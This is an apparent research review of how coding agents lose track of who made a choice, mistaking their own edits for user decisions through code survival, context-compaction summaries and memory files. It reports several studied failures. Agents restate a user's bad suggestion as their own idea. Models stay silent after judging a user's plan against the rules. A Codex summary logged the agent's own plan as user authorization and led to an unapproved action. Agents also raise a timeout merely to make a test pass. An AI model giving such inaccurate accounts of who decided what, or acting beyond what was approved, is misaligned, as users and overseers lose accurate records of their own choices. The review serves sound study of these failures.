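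Baumann and colleagues found that 65.0% of the agent's output survived in sessions where it wrote more than 99% of the committed code, compared with 55.9% in sessions where the user and the agent both contributed. They note that the higher figure may reflect better work by the agent or less scrutiny by the user. An agent that treated survival as approval could therefore mistake a lack of review for evidence of what the user wants.

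Users pushed back in half of all turns, but that doesn't mean they would have objected to the timeout. The researchers' definition of pushback includes reports that something is broken and changes of mind, such as deciding to skip the tests after all. A long timeout breaks nothing on the day the agent writes it. A language model assigned the labels, and it agreed with people on 79 of 100 test prompts about whether a prompt was pushback at all.

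The sample leaves out users who gave up on a session and committed nothing, so the true survival rate is probably lower. Developers who install a tool to track their agents may also pay closer attention than most. The data do not include what users thought of the individual lines they kept, so the study cannot show whether they endorsed the choices in the code they accepted.

### Commits, comments and long use

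A commit is good evidence of what the user wants when it is narrow and the user made it. If the user commits a change to the timeout alone, with a message in their own words about the slow payment service, they have clearly seen the number and had a reason for it. A commit of forty files after a long session shows little about any line in them, and the user may not have made it. In SWE-chat, when agents finished a turn without interruption, their last tool calls were most often Git commands, such as those that commit or publish the work. If an agent made a commit itself and later reads it as the user's approval, it is again treating its own work as evidence of what the user wants.

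In many projects, changes arrive as pull requests, proposals that someone else can review before they are merged into the main code. A merge may not reflect a deliberate decision, however. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), which draws on earlier studies of public repositories, many pull requests from agents get no human review, and people often spend their time steering the agent instead of inspecting the code.

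A review comment is much stronger evidence of what the user wants, provided a person wrote it and it is about the file or setting itself. A user who didn't want a 60-second timeout would rarely write "60 seconds is long, but the provider needs it." If such a comment is twenty times more likely from a user who wants 60 seconds than from one who doesn't, the estimated probability that the user wants it rises from 0.30 to 0.90. A comment on a spelling mistake two lines down is weaker evidence, but it shows that the reviewer was looking at that part of the file.

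A user may not have approved a setting just because nobody has touched it for a year. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed 648,959 lines of code in 215 open-source projects for at least five months after they were merged. People had changed 24.1% of the lines from assistants such as Copilot and Codex, 38.0% of those from Devin, a more autonomous agent, and 34.5% of those written by humans. These percentages give every pull request equal weight. When every line is weighted equally, the differences between agent and human code are not statistically significant. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), a follow-up, examines how far such choices of measurement determine the result.

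Much code probably survives because nobody has had a reason to open the file. Rahman and colleagues found that a file's size and how recently people had changed it predicted later changes better than the code itself did. If survival meant approval, project owners would have to like Copilot's code more than their colleagues' code and Devin's code less, which is possible but not the obvious explanation for the difference in survival.

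Repeated chances to object add evidence only if the user takes a fresh look each time. With the earlier figures of 0.95 and 0.7, five independent reviews would raise the estimate from 0.30 to 0.66. But a user who skipped the payment module the first time will probably skip it the next four times too, and the estimate will stay close to 0.37.

Use in production is strong evidence that the user accepts a setting when a bad value would have caused trouble the user could notice and trace. The checkout timeout matters only when the payment service is slow. If the service has run smoothly for six months, the user has had no reason to learn what the timeout does, so those months are almost no evidence of whether 60 seconds is right. But suppose the service had stalled three times, customers had complained about waiting a minute, and the user had traced the complaints to the timeout and left it alone.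 An agent that found this in the project's records could reasonably say that the user had accepted the 60 seconds.

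## Whether language models can tell their own output from the user's

A 60-second timeout is evidence of what the user wants if the user wrote it, but little or no evidence if the agent did. A coding agent that could recognise its own work would therefore often avoid mistaking it for the user's choices. People have a similar problem when they remember an idea but not whether they heard it or thought of it themselves. Psychologists have studied this for decades, and researchers have recently given language models similar tests. The tests on models use single words, short messages and programming exercises, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether an agent can recognise files it wrote earlier in a project.

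### How people judge where a memory came from

Source monitoring is the process of judging where a remembered item came from. Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay set out the standard account in a 1993 review, *Source Monitoring*. On this account, memories have no label showing their origin, so people infer it from a memory's qualities. A memory of something heard usually includes details such as a voice and a room, while a memory of something imagined has fewer such details and more traces of the mental effort behind it.

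These cues can mislead people. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) describes earlier tests with pairs of words, in which people often mistook words they had imagined for words they had seen. People make this error more often when the words are closely related. If "nurse" comes to mind effortlessly after "doctor", the person has little memory of thinking of it and may conclude that someone else supplied it.

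The comparison does not hold for language models because they have no memory of this kind. A model works only from text, and a file it finds in a new session shows no trace of the effort that went into it. Models do have something like familiarity. *From Simulation to Enaction (2026)* found that a model is more certain about what to write next when its input is its own text than when another model wrote it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models (2026)* reports that models can check text against their earlier internal states to judge whether they meant to write it. But an agent that opens last week's settings file in a new session has no earlier states to check it against.

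### What the role tag contributes

Within a session, the role tag should be enough to identify who wrote a message. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested whether models use it. They put each of 150 short, neutral descriptions into a conversation in turn as an assistant message, a user message and a system message, and asked the model who had written it. The wording was identical each time, so only the tag and the formatting around it could guide the answer.

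Of 25 open-weight models, seven recognised assistant messages as their own. The threshold was low, since a model passed if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages than for the others. Qwen3.8-27B, which passed, gave that answer a probability of 0.77 for assistant messages and at most 0.07 for the rest. Six more models represented assistant messages differently internally but did not use the difference when asked, and the remaining twelve showed neither ability.

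Recognition could depend on small formatting details. Qwen's standard format adds an empty reasoning block to each assistant message. When Li and colleagues removed the block and ran the model without reasoning, the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10. Two of the models that passed still failed to use the information in a number-guessing game, where the right move depended on who had written an earlier message. A coding agent might likewise say correctly, when asked, that it set a timeout itself, yet treat the timeout as the user's choice while working.

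In this experiment, "own" meant only that the text had the assistant's tag, whoever wrote it. A model that relies on the tag will get the author wrong when a harness puts model-written text under the user role. Style can also matter, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion (2026)* found that it can outweigh the tag in a model's internal representation of who is speaking. The neutral descriptions in the first experiment offered few stylistic clues.

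Newer models may be better at telling their own output from the user's. Qwen3.8-27B represents its own messages differently from the user's, while two earlier versions with the same architecture do not. Li and colleagues suspect that models learn this distinction when developers train them to act inside a harness, but they have not tested the idea.

### Words the model made up and words it received

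The experiments by Ranjan and colleagues come closest to testing misattribution, because the models produced some of the material themselves. In half the trials, the model received two related words and had to copy the second. In the other half, it received only the first word and had to make up a related one. The researchers then asked the model whether the second word was "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own), and how confident it was. They tested four versions of Google's Gemma 3, along with Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4.

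In the first experiment, the question about a word pair's source came in the same request as the pair or a few messages later. In the second, the model worked through 10 or 20 pairs and then answered questions about their source, all in the same conversation. In half of these delayed tests, the researchers told the model after each answer whether it was right.

| Test | Own words identified | Supplied words identified | Average of the two |
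|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 100% | From about 50% to 100%, depending on the model and format | Varies |
| Delayed, no feedback | 38.5% | 76.3% | 57.4% |
| Delayed, with feedback | 56.7% | 56.5% | 56.6% |

The perfect score in the immediate test does not by itself show that models can tell their own words from supplied ones, because a model that always answered "internal" would also get 100% on its own words. Most models leaned towards that answer. Some of their errors on supplied words occurred because they had written a different word instead of copying the one supplied. The largest models did well on both kinds of word. Llama 3.3, for instance, identified 94% of the supplied words in one format and all of them in the other.

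After a delay without feedback, the models attributed about 62% of their own words to an outside source. Coding agents err in the same direction when they mistake their own work for the user's, but much of the error here came from response bias, a tendency to give one answer whatever the evidence. The models also called 76% of the supplied words external, only 15 points more.

Most of that difference probably came from Llama 3.3. Ranjan and colleagues used a statistic called d′ to measure how well each model could tell the two sources apart. A d′ of zero means the model can't separate them at all. Llama 3.3 scored about 2.0 in the shorter delayed test and 1.6 in the longer one, while most of the other models scored near zero. One version of Gemma labelled all its own words as supplied in 376 of 400 runs.

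Feedback changed the models' bias more than their ability to tell their own words from the supplied ones. They correctly identified more of their own words and fewer of the supplied ones, but the average of the two rates barely changed. The effect varied by model. In the shorter test, Llama 3.3's d′ rose to about 2.3, while the smallest Gemma began to give reversed answers and scored about −0.95. If a user tells an agent that it has credited them with its own work, the agent may become less likely to attribute work to the user without getting better at telling whose work it is.

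An agent's confidence may not help either, since in the delayed tests the models were on average no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Ranjan and colleagues say the advantage for supplied words fits the psychological account, in which people remember things they perceived in richer detail. A habit of answering "external" is a simpler explanation for the models with a d′ near zero, since they showed almost no sign of using any details.

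These results may not carry over to today's coding agents, which run on much more capable models. The tests also used single words rather than code or files. The researchers kept the default limit on conversation length in the program that ran the models. If the longer conversations exceeded that limit, some questions were about words no longer in the model's context. An agent in a new session also lacks the old conversation, but a script gives it far more evidence of who wrote it than a single word does.

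### When the user's idea becomes the agent's

Agents also make the reverse error and present the user's ideas as their own. In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how agents respond to bad advice. The name comes from the XY problem, in which someone asks for help with an attempted solution, X, when they need something else, Y. The researchers added a plausible but wrong suggestion to each task they took from six existing benchmarks. For the coding tasks, a model that could see the correct fix wrote the suggestion, which began with "I think". The project and the tests stayed the same, so the drop in score showed how much the advice had misled the agent.

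The five models did worse on every benchmark, with one exception. The largest drop was on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%, a relative drop of 46.7%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, the relative drops ranged from 9.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 20.5% for GPT 5.5.

Wu and colleagues also examined how agents working on SWE-bench Verified described the bad advice. A language model picked out claims attributed to someone, as in "I think" or "the user suggested", and judged whether each one took up the misleading suggestion. Compared with runs without a suggestion, the share of claims that presented the suggested idea in the first person more than doubled in both models they checked. In one case, a user blamed a bug in Django, a framework for building websites, on a login form that did not clean its input.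 Gemini 3.5 Flash later wrote, "Initially, I thought this was just a data cleaning problem".

Some of these claims may show agreement rather than confusion, since a person who finds a suggestion convincing may also say "I think". The check also depended on a language model's judgement. But in the Django case, the agent gave a false history of the idea within a single session. If it had put the same sentence in a handoff note, a later agent could not have learned from the note that the user had proposed the form as the cause.

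XYEval also gives a rough idea of the harm misattribution might cause. When agents wrongly followed advice, they accepted it as fact without examining it in 54% to 89% of cases, depending on the model, and explicitly appealed to the user's authority in no more than 10%. An agent that mistook its own guess for the user's suggestion might be just as slow to question it.

In simulated customer-service conversations, three Gemini models usually recognised in their reasoning that the user's plan was flawed or against the rules, but in 23% to 34% of those cases they did not tell the user. A coding agent could similarly doubt a 60-second timeout and still write code that relies on it without asking.

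### Recognising text and code without a tag

When an agent opens a file in a new session, the harness tags the contents as a tool result whether the user or an agent wrote them. The agent then has to judge from the contents who wrote them. Studies disagree about how well models recognise their own text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* cites one study that found some ability to do so, and another in which models instead chose whichever answer they thought best.

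*Self-Generated Text Recognition (2026)* traced part of the disagreement to how researchers pose the question and what kind of text they use. It also found that models judge partly by the quality of the text. In *Know Thyself? (2025)*, most models rarely labeled a text as their own, and they did about as well as chance when asked which of ten models had written it.

In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) ran similar tests with code. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, solved short Python exercises. Each model then saw solutions one at a time, some its own and some from other models, and answered whether it had written each one. The researchers averaged each model's accuracy on its own code with its accuracy on the other models' code, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%, the same as chance. Scores ranged from 49% to 58% across 15 combinations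 of model and exercise set.

The models differed mainly in how often they identified code as their own. GPT-5 never did so in 1,668 trials, while Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 58% to 97% of the solutions, depending on the set. A coding agent that answered like GPT-5 would never recognise its own earlier work, and one that answered like Grok would mistake much of the user's work for its own.

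When the models had to pick their own solution out of two, most tended to choose the longer and better documented one. Models that wrote long solutions therefore appeared to recognise their own work, and models that wrote short ones did worse than chance. In a related test, GPT-5.3-Codex had to say which of two solutions came from Claude Opus 4.6 and was right only 7.8% of the time. It could tell the two styles apart but usually attached the wrong name, perhaps because it expected Claude to document its code, which Opus had rarely done in these exercises. A coding agent that assumes tidy, well-commented code is its own could similarly mistake a careful user's code for its own.

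The code still contained evidence of its author after Barkhordar and Thapa removed comments and other documentation, standardised the formatting and renamed local variables. A simple classifier trained on examples picked out GPT-5's solution in 93% to 96% of pairs, while no untrained model got more than 58% right on those pairs. However, the study compared models with one another, not with users. Most of the models were small or fast versions, and their solutions averaged 7 to 20 lines, so the results may differ for stronger models and longer files.

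### The limit on judging by text alone

Better models could make more use of the evidence in an artifact, but they can't get past the overlap between what users and agents write. Let P(x) be the probability that an artifact the user wrote has the content x, and Q(x) the same probability for the agent. The total variation distance d measures how much the two distributions differ:

d = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, summed over all possible contents x

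It is 0 if users and agents write the same things equally often, and 1 if they never write the same thing. Now take any rule that looks only at the content and accepts some artifacts as the user's. If A is the set of contents it accepts, the difference between its two acceptance rates is

P(A) − Q(A) = Σ [P(x) − Q(x)], summed over all x in A

This is largest when A contains exactly the contents that users write more often than agents do. Because P and Q each add up to 1, the total by which P exceeds Q on those contents equals the total by which Q exceeds P on all the others. Each total is half of Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, which is d. Therefore

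P(A) − Q(A) ≤ d

A rule that decides doubtful cases at random can do no better, because its acceptance rates are averages over rules that don't.

When d = 0.2, a rule that accepts 90% of the user's files must also accept at least 70% of the agent's. A stricter rule that accepts 10% of the agent's files can accept at most 30% of the user's, so most of the user's work would be treated as leftovers. The best possible average accuracy on the two kinds of file is (1 + d)/2, or 60%.

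The real results can be worse than the limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users and agents choose timeouts as follows:

| Timeout | Share of users' choices | Share of agents' choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 40% | 20% |
| 30 seconds | 35% | 35% |
| 60 seconds | 25% | 45% |

Here d is 0.2. A rule that accepts timeouts of 10 and 30 seconds accepts 75% of the users' timeouts and 55% of the agents', the full difference of 20 points. To accept 90% of the users' timeouts, it would also have to accept three in five of the 60-second ones, and would then accept 82% of the agents'.

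Longer artifacts usually give a rule more evidence of who wrote them. The classifier's success suggests that d can be large for whole programs, at least between models. A bare number or a one-line note shows little style, so d is likely to be small for the kind of artifact that causes trouble in the checkout example.

The distance also shrinks when users write their code with agents. The later agent needs to recognise the user's choices, but an agent may have typed many of them at the user's request. Let s be the share of the user's chosen files that an agent wrote, and suppose these files look like the ones the agent made unasked. The distribution of the user's chosen files is then (1 − s)P + sQ. Its difference from Q is (1 − s)(P − Q), so the distance falls from d to (1 − s)d. If d is 0.8 for files the user wrote by hand and agents wrote three quarters of the user's chosen files, the distance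 is 0.2.

The assumption is strong, because a requested feature may look quite different from a forgotten test script. But where it holds, heavy use of agents leaves very little evidence for telling files the user wanted from files the agent made unasked. If s is 0.99, as it might be in the SWE-chat sessions where agents wrote nearly all the committed code, the distance is at most 0.01, so a rule that accepts 90% of the files the user wanted also accepts at least 89% of those the agent made unasked.

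## What summaries and resumed sessions do to the record of who said what

A coding agent can tell little from a setting's text about who chose it, so it needs a record of what happened. The best record is usually the stored conversation, but in a long session compaction replaces it with a summary written by a model. Researchers have measured how often such summaries lose the user's instructions, but not how often they attribute the agent's choices to the user. Apart from one user's report about Codex, the evidence on this misattribution is indirect.

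### How a harness compacts a conversation

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that harnesses usually start compaction when the conversation fills 90% to 95% of the context window. OpenCode, the open-source harness used in the study, counts the tokens after every model turn and compacts once they reach a set budget. The trigger does not depend on what the agent is doing, so compaction can happen between the agent's change to the timeout and its closing message to the user. The model then writes that message knowing about the change only from the summary.

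Some harnesses first try to free space without a summary. For a comparison of methods in *CliffCompaction*, Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Claude Code's two-stage scheme. The first stage empties old tool results but keeps the tool calls and the five most recent results. If that doesn't free enough space, the second stage has a model summarize the older part of the conversation.

The wording of a summary request affects what the summary keeps. OpenCode's request covers what the agent did, what it is working on, which files it is changing, what comes next, the user's key requests and constraints, and important technical decisions with the reasons for them. It doesn't cover who made those decisions. Claude Code's standard request has the model write an analysis before the summary, and Fei and colleagues found that the harness deletes the analysis before the session continues. If the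 model noted there that the timeout was its own guess, the note is lost unless the summary repeats it.

The harness then starts a fresh conversation from the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. Claude Code also reloads its memory files and some recently changed files from disk. In the sessions that Fei and colleagues recorded, Claude Code's instruction was to carry on "without asking the user any further questions". That makes sense in the middle of a task, but it discourages the agent from asking whether the user wanted 60 seconds.

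The summary enters the new conversation as a user message. Fei and colleagues observed this at all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded in Claude Code and Codex, and found the same behavior when they read the code of eight more harnesses (Gemini CLI, OpenHands, Cline, Goose, Aider, Qwen Code, Kimi CLI and LangChain). To collect so many cases, they set the limits far below normal, at 15,000 tokens in Codex. A low limit changes how often compaction happens, but there is no obvious reason it would change the role the harness assigns to the summary. The Codex result applies only when Codex compacts on the user's machine, not on OpenAI's server.

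The harness, or any program that reads the stored session, can still distinguish a summary from a message the user typed. Claude Code stores the summary under the user role with a field that marks it as a compaction summary, and Codex attaches a similar tag. The model has only the text it receives, which in Codex includes a preface attributing the summary to another language model.

### From "I raised the timeout" to "the timeout is 60 s"

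Suppose the first checkout session had run long enough to be compacted twice. Before the first compaction, the conversation contains a message from the agent: "I raised the timeout from 5 to 60 seconds so that the test can pass." The message is labeled with the assistant role, and it shows who made the change, the old value and the reason.

The first summary might list "raised checkout timeout to 60 s, added retry wrapper, test passes" as completed work. This leaves out the word "I" and the original 5 s timeout. A reader can still guess that the agent made the change, because the list describes the agent's work.

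By the second compaction, the edit is no longer recent and the next model mainly needs to know the current value, so the second summary might read "checkout timeout is 60 s". If the summarizing model lists that line under completed work, its origin is unclear, but if it lists the line among the user's requests and constraints, a later agent will read it as something the user asked for.

The model that writes the second summary also has worse evidence than the one that wrote the first. The first model saw the edit among the assistant's own actions, but the second sees the 60-second timeout in a user message, alongside things the user actually requested. The second model could write "the user wants a 60 s timeout" and still be faithful to its input.

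A summary can lose track of who made a choice even when the model is told to be precise. Fei and colleagues found that Claude Code's summary requests include instructions to keep details such as names, numbers and exact wording. Those instructions help preserve the number 60, which the next agent could have found in the code anyway, but the summary may still omit who chose it, which may be recorded only in the conversation.

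Fei and colleagues also cite a real case from August 2026, in which a Codex user reported that a summary had recorded the assistant's own plan as the user's authorization. This led to an action in another task that the user had not approved. This single report shows that compaction can cause misattribution in the full sense, but not how often it does.

### What summaries leave out

Forgetting what the user said is a separate error, but it can make misattribution harder to notice. If the shop's owner had banned longer timeouts, and a summary kept the 60-second timeout but dropped the ban, nothing left in the conversation would give the agent reason to doubt that the owner chose 60 seconds.

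Salle and colleagues measured this kind of loss in 44 Claude Code sessions from SWE-chat, the collection of real coding-agent sessions. A language model listed 269 constraints that users had stated and that still applied when compaction began. The researchers then showed a model only the summary and the list, and asked whether an agent working from the summary would still know about each constraint.

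On this test, the summaries had dropped 19% of the constraints. A second judge from a different family of models put the figure at 24.5%, and the two judges agreed on about 89% of the constraints. The losses varied a great deal by type:

| Type of constraint | Example | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement | Show a warning under a certain condition | 6.2% |
| Process instruction | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
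| Scope exclusion | Don't touch a certain file | 36.8% |

Leaving an exclusion out of a summary can reverse the meaning of a request. *Slipstream* (2026) gives an example in which an agent had finished editing a.py and was supposed to leave b.py untouched. The instruction in the summary, however, was to remove a function "from everywhere". The agent did so, which broke the code and made the tests fail.

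Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, which includes what to build next but not what it must avoid doing. They also note that an agent can often recover a feature requirement by reading its own files, whereas a rule about how to work may exist only in the conversation. The record of who chose the 60 seconds may also exist only there, unless the agent put a comment beside the value or explained the change in a commit.

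Losses can build up over several compactions. Salle and colleagues also studied ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild an existing program from scratch. Three rules forbid copying the original, using the internet, and deriving the implementation from the original. On average, the first summary in a run omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93, and the thirtieth 2.65. Each new summary draws on the previous one, so there is no obvious way to recover a rule once it has been omitted.

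Some of that increase may come from differences between models. At the lowest compaction threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run and Claude Opus 4.6 about five times, so few of the late summaries can have come from Opus. Opus also dropped far fewer of the three rules, on average 0.51 per summary compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

How much harm these omissions do is less clear. In the SWE-chat sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that later became relevant (29%), compared with 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%). This difference could easily be due to chance, and Salle and colleagues do not claim that dropping a constraint causes violations. Half of the dropped constraints never became relevant again.

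The study also couldn't detect misattribution, because the researchers deliberately left out constraints that only the agent had stated. Someone could measure it by reversing the check, taking each requirement that a summary credits to the user and searching the earlier conversation for words in which the user stated or accepted it.

### Entries with no evidence behind them

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) reports a check of this kind, but it compared summaries with the results of earlier tool calls, not with the user's words. It traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent was acting on a specific entry in the summary. Of those 29 entries, 22 had no support in any earlier result, 3 contradicted one, and 4 were supported.

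According to the paper, the agent can't distinguish what the tools established from what the summarizing model inferred, and it treats both as fact. The counts show that agents act on unsupported entries. They don't show how risky such an entry is, because they cover only failures, and successful runs may contain many unsupported entries too.

Nous Research places a notice before every summary, telling its Hermes agent to treat the text as "background reference, NOT as active instructions". This could stop the agent from obeying a false entry about the timeout. But the notice covers the whole summary, so the agent may also give less weight to entries that correctly report what the user asked for.

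*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (July 2026) describes a related mistake in Claude Code. A command times out after printing part of its output. The summary then records the partial output as a confirmed result, and later sessions rely on it without rerunning the command, even when they use a newer model. According to the paper, the agent confuses what appeared on the screen with what the program saved.

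The evidence for this is thin. The paper documents the failure in a single tool, and its abstract doesn't give the number of cases or a rate. If the account is right, it shows that the mistake can happen. A coding agent might make a similar mistake after the checkout test passes once with a 60-second timeout, and write "checkout requires 60 s" in its summary.

### Why an agent may not check the summary

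An agent that doubted a summary could reread the files. Nguyen and colleagues counted how often agents reread files, using one model, Kimi K2.7, on the real software issues in SWE-bench Verified. They limited the context to 16,000 tokens and compared four compaction methods with runs that had none. Without compaction, the agent reread files 10.9 times per task.

| Method | What the agent sees in place of older material | Extra rereads per task |
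|---|---|---|
| Summary | A continuous account in prose | 2.35 |
| Sliding window | Nothing, because the oldest messages are gone | 3.80 |
| Cleared tool results, then a summary if needed | Tool calls without their results | 4.68 |
| CliffCompaction | Shortened tool calls, with long results missing | 5.04 |

Agents given only a summary were also the only ones to open fewer new files than agents without compaction. Nguyen and colleagues think an agent accepts a plausible paraphrase but goes back to the source when it can see that something is missing.

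Alternatively, the summaries may have contained what the agent needed, so it had less reason to look. The success rates don't show which explanation is right, since agents solved 70.3% of the issues with summaries and between 71.0% and 72.8% with the other methods. The finding also comes from one model on one benchmark, with a very small context limit.

Rereading the code wouldn't be enough to catch a misattribution. An agent that reopens the checkout file finds the same 60 seconds, which seems to confirm the summary. To learn who set that value, it has to search the Git history or the old transcript, and the line "checkout timeout is 60 s" gives it no reason to.

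Salle and colleagues tested whether access to the old conversation helps agents. Before each compaction, the harness saved the full history to a file and put the file's location in the summary. This did not improve results on any of their three benchmarks. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce published research, GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. These scores measure task performance, not attribution, so the file might still help an agent that checked where the timeout came from.

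### When the reasoning goes and the workaround stays

Before a model acts, it often writes out its reasoning. In the checkout session, this might have included "60 is a guess, so someone should fix the slow payment call properly". A harness can remove this text from the conversation while leaving the edit in place. Salle and colleagues note that Anthropic's API has separate options for clearing old reasoning and old tool results. A session can therefore lose the reason for a change even if it is never summarized.

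CliffCompaction, proposed by Nguyen and colleagues, shortens text instead of rewriting it. It keeps the first 300 characters of each piece of reasoning and a brief version of each tool call. At the next compaction, it discards these shortened versions and shortens only what came later. It keeps the original task description and the most recent messages in full.

If the timeout edit is no longer recent, the methods leave the following traces:

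| What the harness did | The agent's edit | Output of the failing test | The agent's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared old tool results | Complete | Gone | Complete |
| Cleared old reasoning | Complete | Complete | Gone |
| Used CliffCompaction once | Shortened | Gone if longer than 500 characters | First 300 characters |
| Used CliffCompaction twice | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Replaced the history with a summary | Whatever the summary includes | Whatever the summary includes | Whatever the summary includes |

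A shortened record can still show who made a change. When an agent edits files through typed commands, CliffCompaction keeps the first 150 characters of each one, which is enough to include a one-line change from 5 to 60. The next model's context would then include both numbers, in a command recognisable as an agent's. A second compaction would remove that evidence.

If only the reasoning disappears, the model can still see that the agent made the edit, so it usually doesn't attribute the edit to the user. But it can't see that the number was a guess, and it may defend the timeout with an invented reason, such as a requirement of the payment service. If a later summary drops the edit as well, only the number and the invented reason remain, and together they look much more like a deliberate decision than the number did alone.

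Losing reasoning can also hurt an agent's work. Salle and colleagues ran a version of OpenCode that removed all but the most recent reasoning before each summary. GPT-5.4's score on PaperBench fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did no worse. The comparison used only three of the benchmark's 20 research papers, so it is weak evidence about how much any particular model depends on its earlier reasoning.

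Resuming a compacted session doesn't restore the lost material, but the user may remember the whole exchange and assume the agent does too.

### What a good summary can preserve

A summary can preserve who said or did what. The model that writes the first summary of a session is better placed to record this than any later reader, because it still has the original messages, labeled with the correct roles. It could write "agent raised checkout timeout from 5 to 60 s to make the test pass; user not consulted".

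Most of what users say survives summarization. In the SWE-chat sessions, the summaries preserved 81% of constraints and almost 94% of feature requirements. Opus 4.6 never lost all three ProgramBench rules in a single summary. Salle and colleagues report that only about 17% of constraints survived in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), which tested artificial constraints added to public datasets. They note that it used mostly open-weight models with smaller context windows. The gap suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the model and the kind of session.

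Asking the model to record who said what in the summary would probably help, but wouldn't guarantee that it does. OpenCode's summary request explicitly asks for constraints that should persist, and the models still dropped many of them.

Fei and colleagues propose a remedy in which the harness marks each user message when it arrives and copies it word for word, in the original order, whenever it compacts the conversation. The part of the system that decides what the user has authorized reads only these messages, so its record doesn't depend on how well the model summarizes. The agent continues to work from the summary. Codex already does something partly similar by keeping some user messages and placing the summary after them.

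Keeping the user's words should take little space in the context. Nguyen and colleagues found that in a set of command-line tasks, tool calls and their results took up 84% of the context, while the system prompt and task description together took up 2.4%. Users type more in an ordinary interactive session, but usually far less than the tools print.

An agent with access to the user's exact words could not reasonably call the 60-second checkout timeout the user's setting. The user only asked for a passing test and said thank you, so an agent that searched those messages for a timeout would find none.

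The user's messages alone are not always enough. If the user had replied "yes, do that" when the agent suggested 60 seconds, the harness would have to keep the agent's proposal as well. Pasted text is another problem, because Fei and colleagues count anything users paste into a message as their own. A user who started a new session by pasting in the agent's last summary would therefore be counted as the author of "checkout timeout is 60 s".

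## Memory files and handoff notes written by the agent

A new session doesn't see the first checkout conversation, only the line "checkout uses a 60 s timeout" that the agent left in a memory file. Instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md hold standing rules for agents on a project. Agents also write short memories on their own for later sessions, and some write handoff notes about a single unfinished task.

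The companies' documentation is direct evidence of who writes these notes and how agents receive them. Researchers have measured how notes written by coding agents exaggerate what happened, but not how often the notes attribute the agent's choices to the user.

### Who writes the notes in four products

| Product and store | Who writes it | What the user can see | How it reaches the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
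| Claude Code, CLAUDE.md | The user, or Claude on request | A file in the project | In full at the start of a session, as a user message |
| Claude Code, auto memory | Claude, by default | A "Writing memory" notice, and files to open | The start of an index file, with the rest on demand |
| Codex, AGENTS.md | Anyone who edits the project | A file in the project | Joined with similar files, up to a size limit |
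| Codex, memories | A model in the background, if the user turns this on | Files to open | Added to later sessions |
| Cursor, project rules | The user, or the agent on request | A file in the project | At the start of the input, either always or when relevant |
| GitHub Copilot, repository facts | Copilot | A list that repository owners can review | Added to the prompt, then checked against the code |
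| GitHub Copilot, user preferences | Copilot | A list in the user's settings | Added to the prompt, and the agent judges whether each still applies |

Claude Code has CLAUDE.md for the user's instructions and auto memory for Claude's own notes, but the two can mix. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, when a user tells Claude to remember that the tests need a certain database, Claude saves this to auto memory, so the agent's notes contain an instruction from the user. When the user runs the /init command, Claude studies the project and drafts a CLAUDE.md, so the agent's guesses can end up in the file meant for the user's rules.

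Labeling an entry in the file as the agent's own may not help if the label is an HTML comment. Claude Code removes HTML comments on their own lines before it loads CLAUDE.md, so an agent would see a comment like "added by Claude, not confirmed" only if it opened the file itself.

Soldani lists four types of auto-memory entry: the user's role and working preferences, feedback, ongoing project work, and places to look things up. Feedback includes corrections the user gave and approaches the user confirmed, so these entries come close to recording what the user endorsed. However, Claude writes the entries, and Soldani warns that nothing checks them before a later session uses them. Claude Code also deletes transcripts after a set period but keeps the memory files, so a note can remain after the only record of how it came about is gone.

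Codex separates instruction files from memory files more firmly. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex joins the instruction files from the project's top folder down to the current one, and later files override earlier ones. Memories are stored outside the project. OpenAI's *Memories* describes them as generated files that include supporting evidence from earlier conversations, and tells teams to keep required rules in AGENTS.md instead. One model extracts entries from each conversation and another can consolidate them, so Codex may reword an entry twice before an agent reads it.

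Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor's *Rules* explains that a user can write a rule by hand or have the agent generate one, and both go into the same folder. Each rule has fields for its description, the files it covers and whether it always applies, but none for its author. Because Cursor also reads CLAUDE.md, a line that Claude Code wrote there can reach another company's agent, which has no access to the session in which it was written.

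Cursor had a feature called Memories, which it described as "automatically generated rules". A second model extracted these rules from the user's chats, and in version 1.2 Cursor let users edit and approve them before the agent used them. It is unclear what happened to the feature afterwards, because forum replies disagree. One in the thread *Are my memories gone?* (2025) says that Cursor removed it on purpose, while a later one in *Memory tool dissapeared* says that only the screen for managing it has gone.

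GitHub Copilot divides its memory mainly by subject, storing facts about a repository separately from what GitHub calls "implied or stated" preferences of the user. A preference may come with a quotation from the user, which would let a later agent check whether the user said it. GitHub (2026) announced in May that the permission prompt for saving an entry now also shows the user which kind it is.

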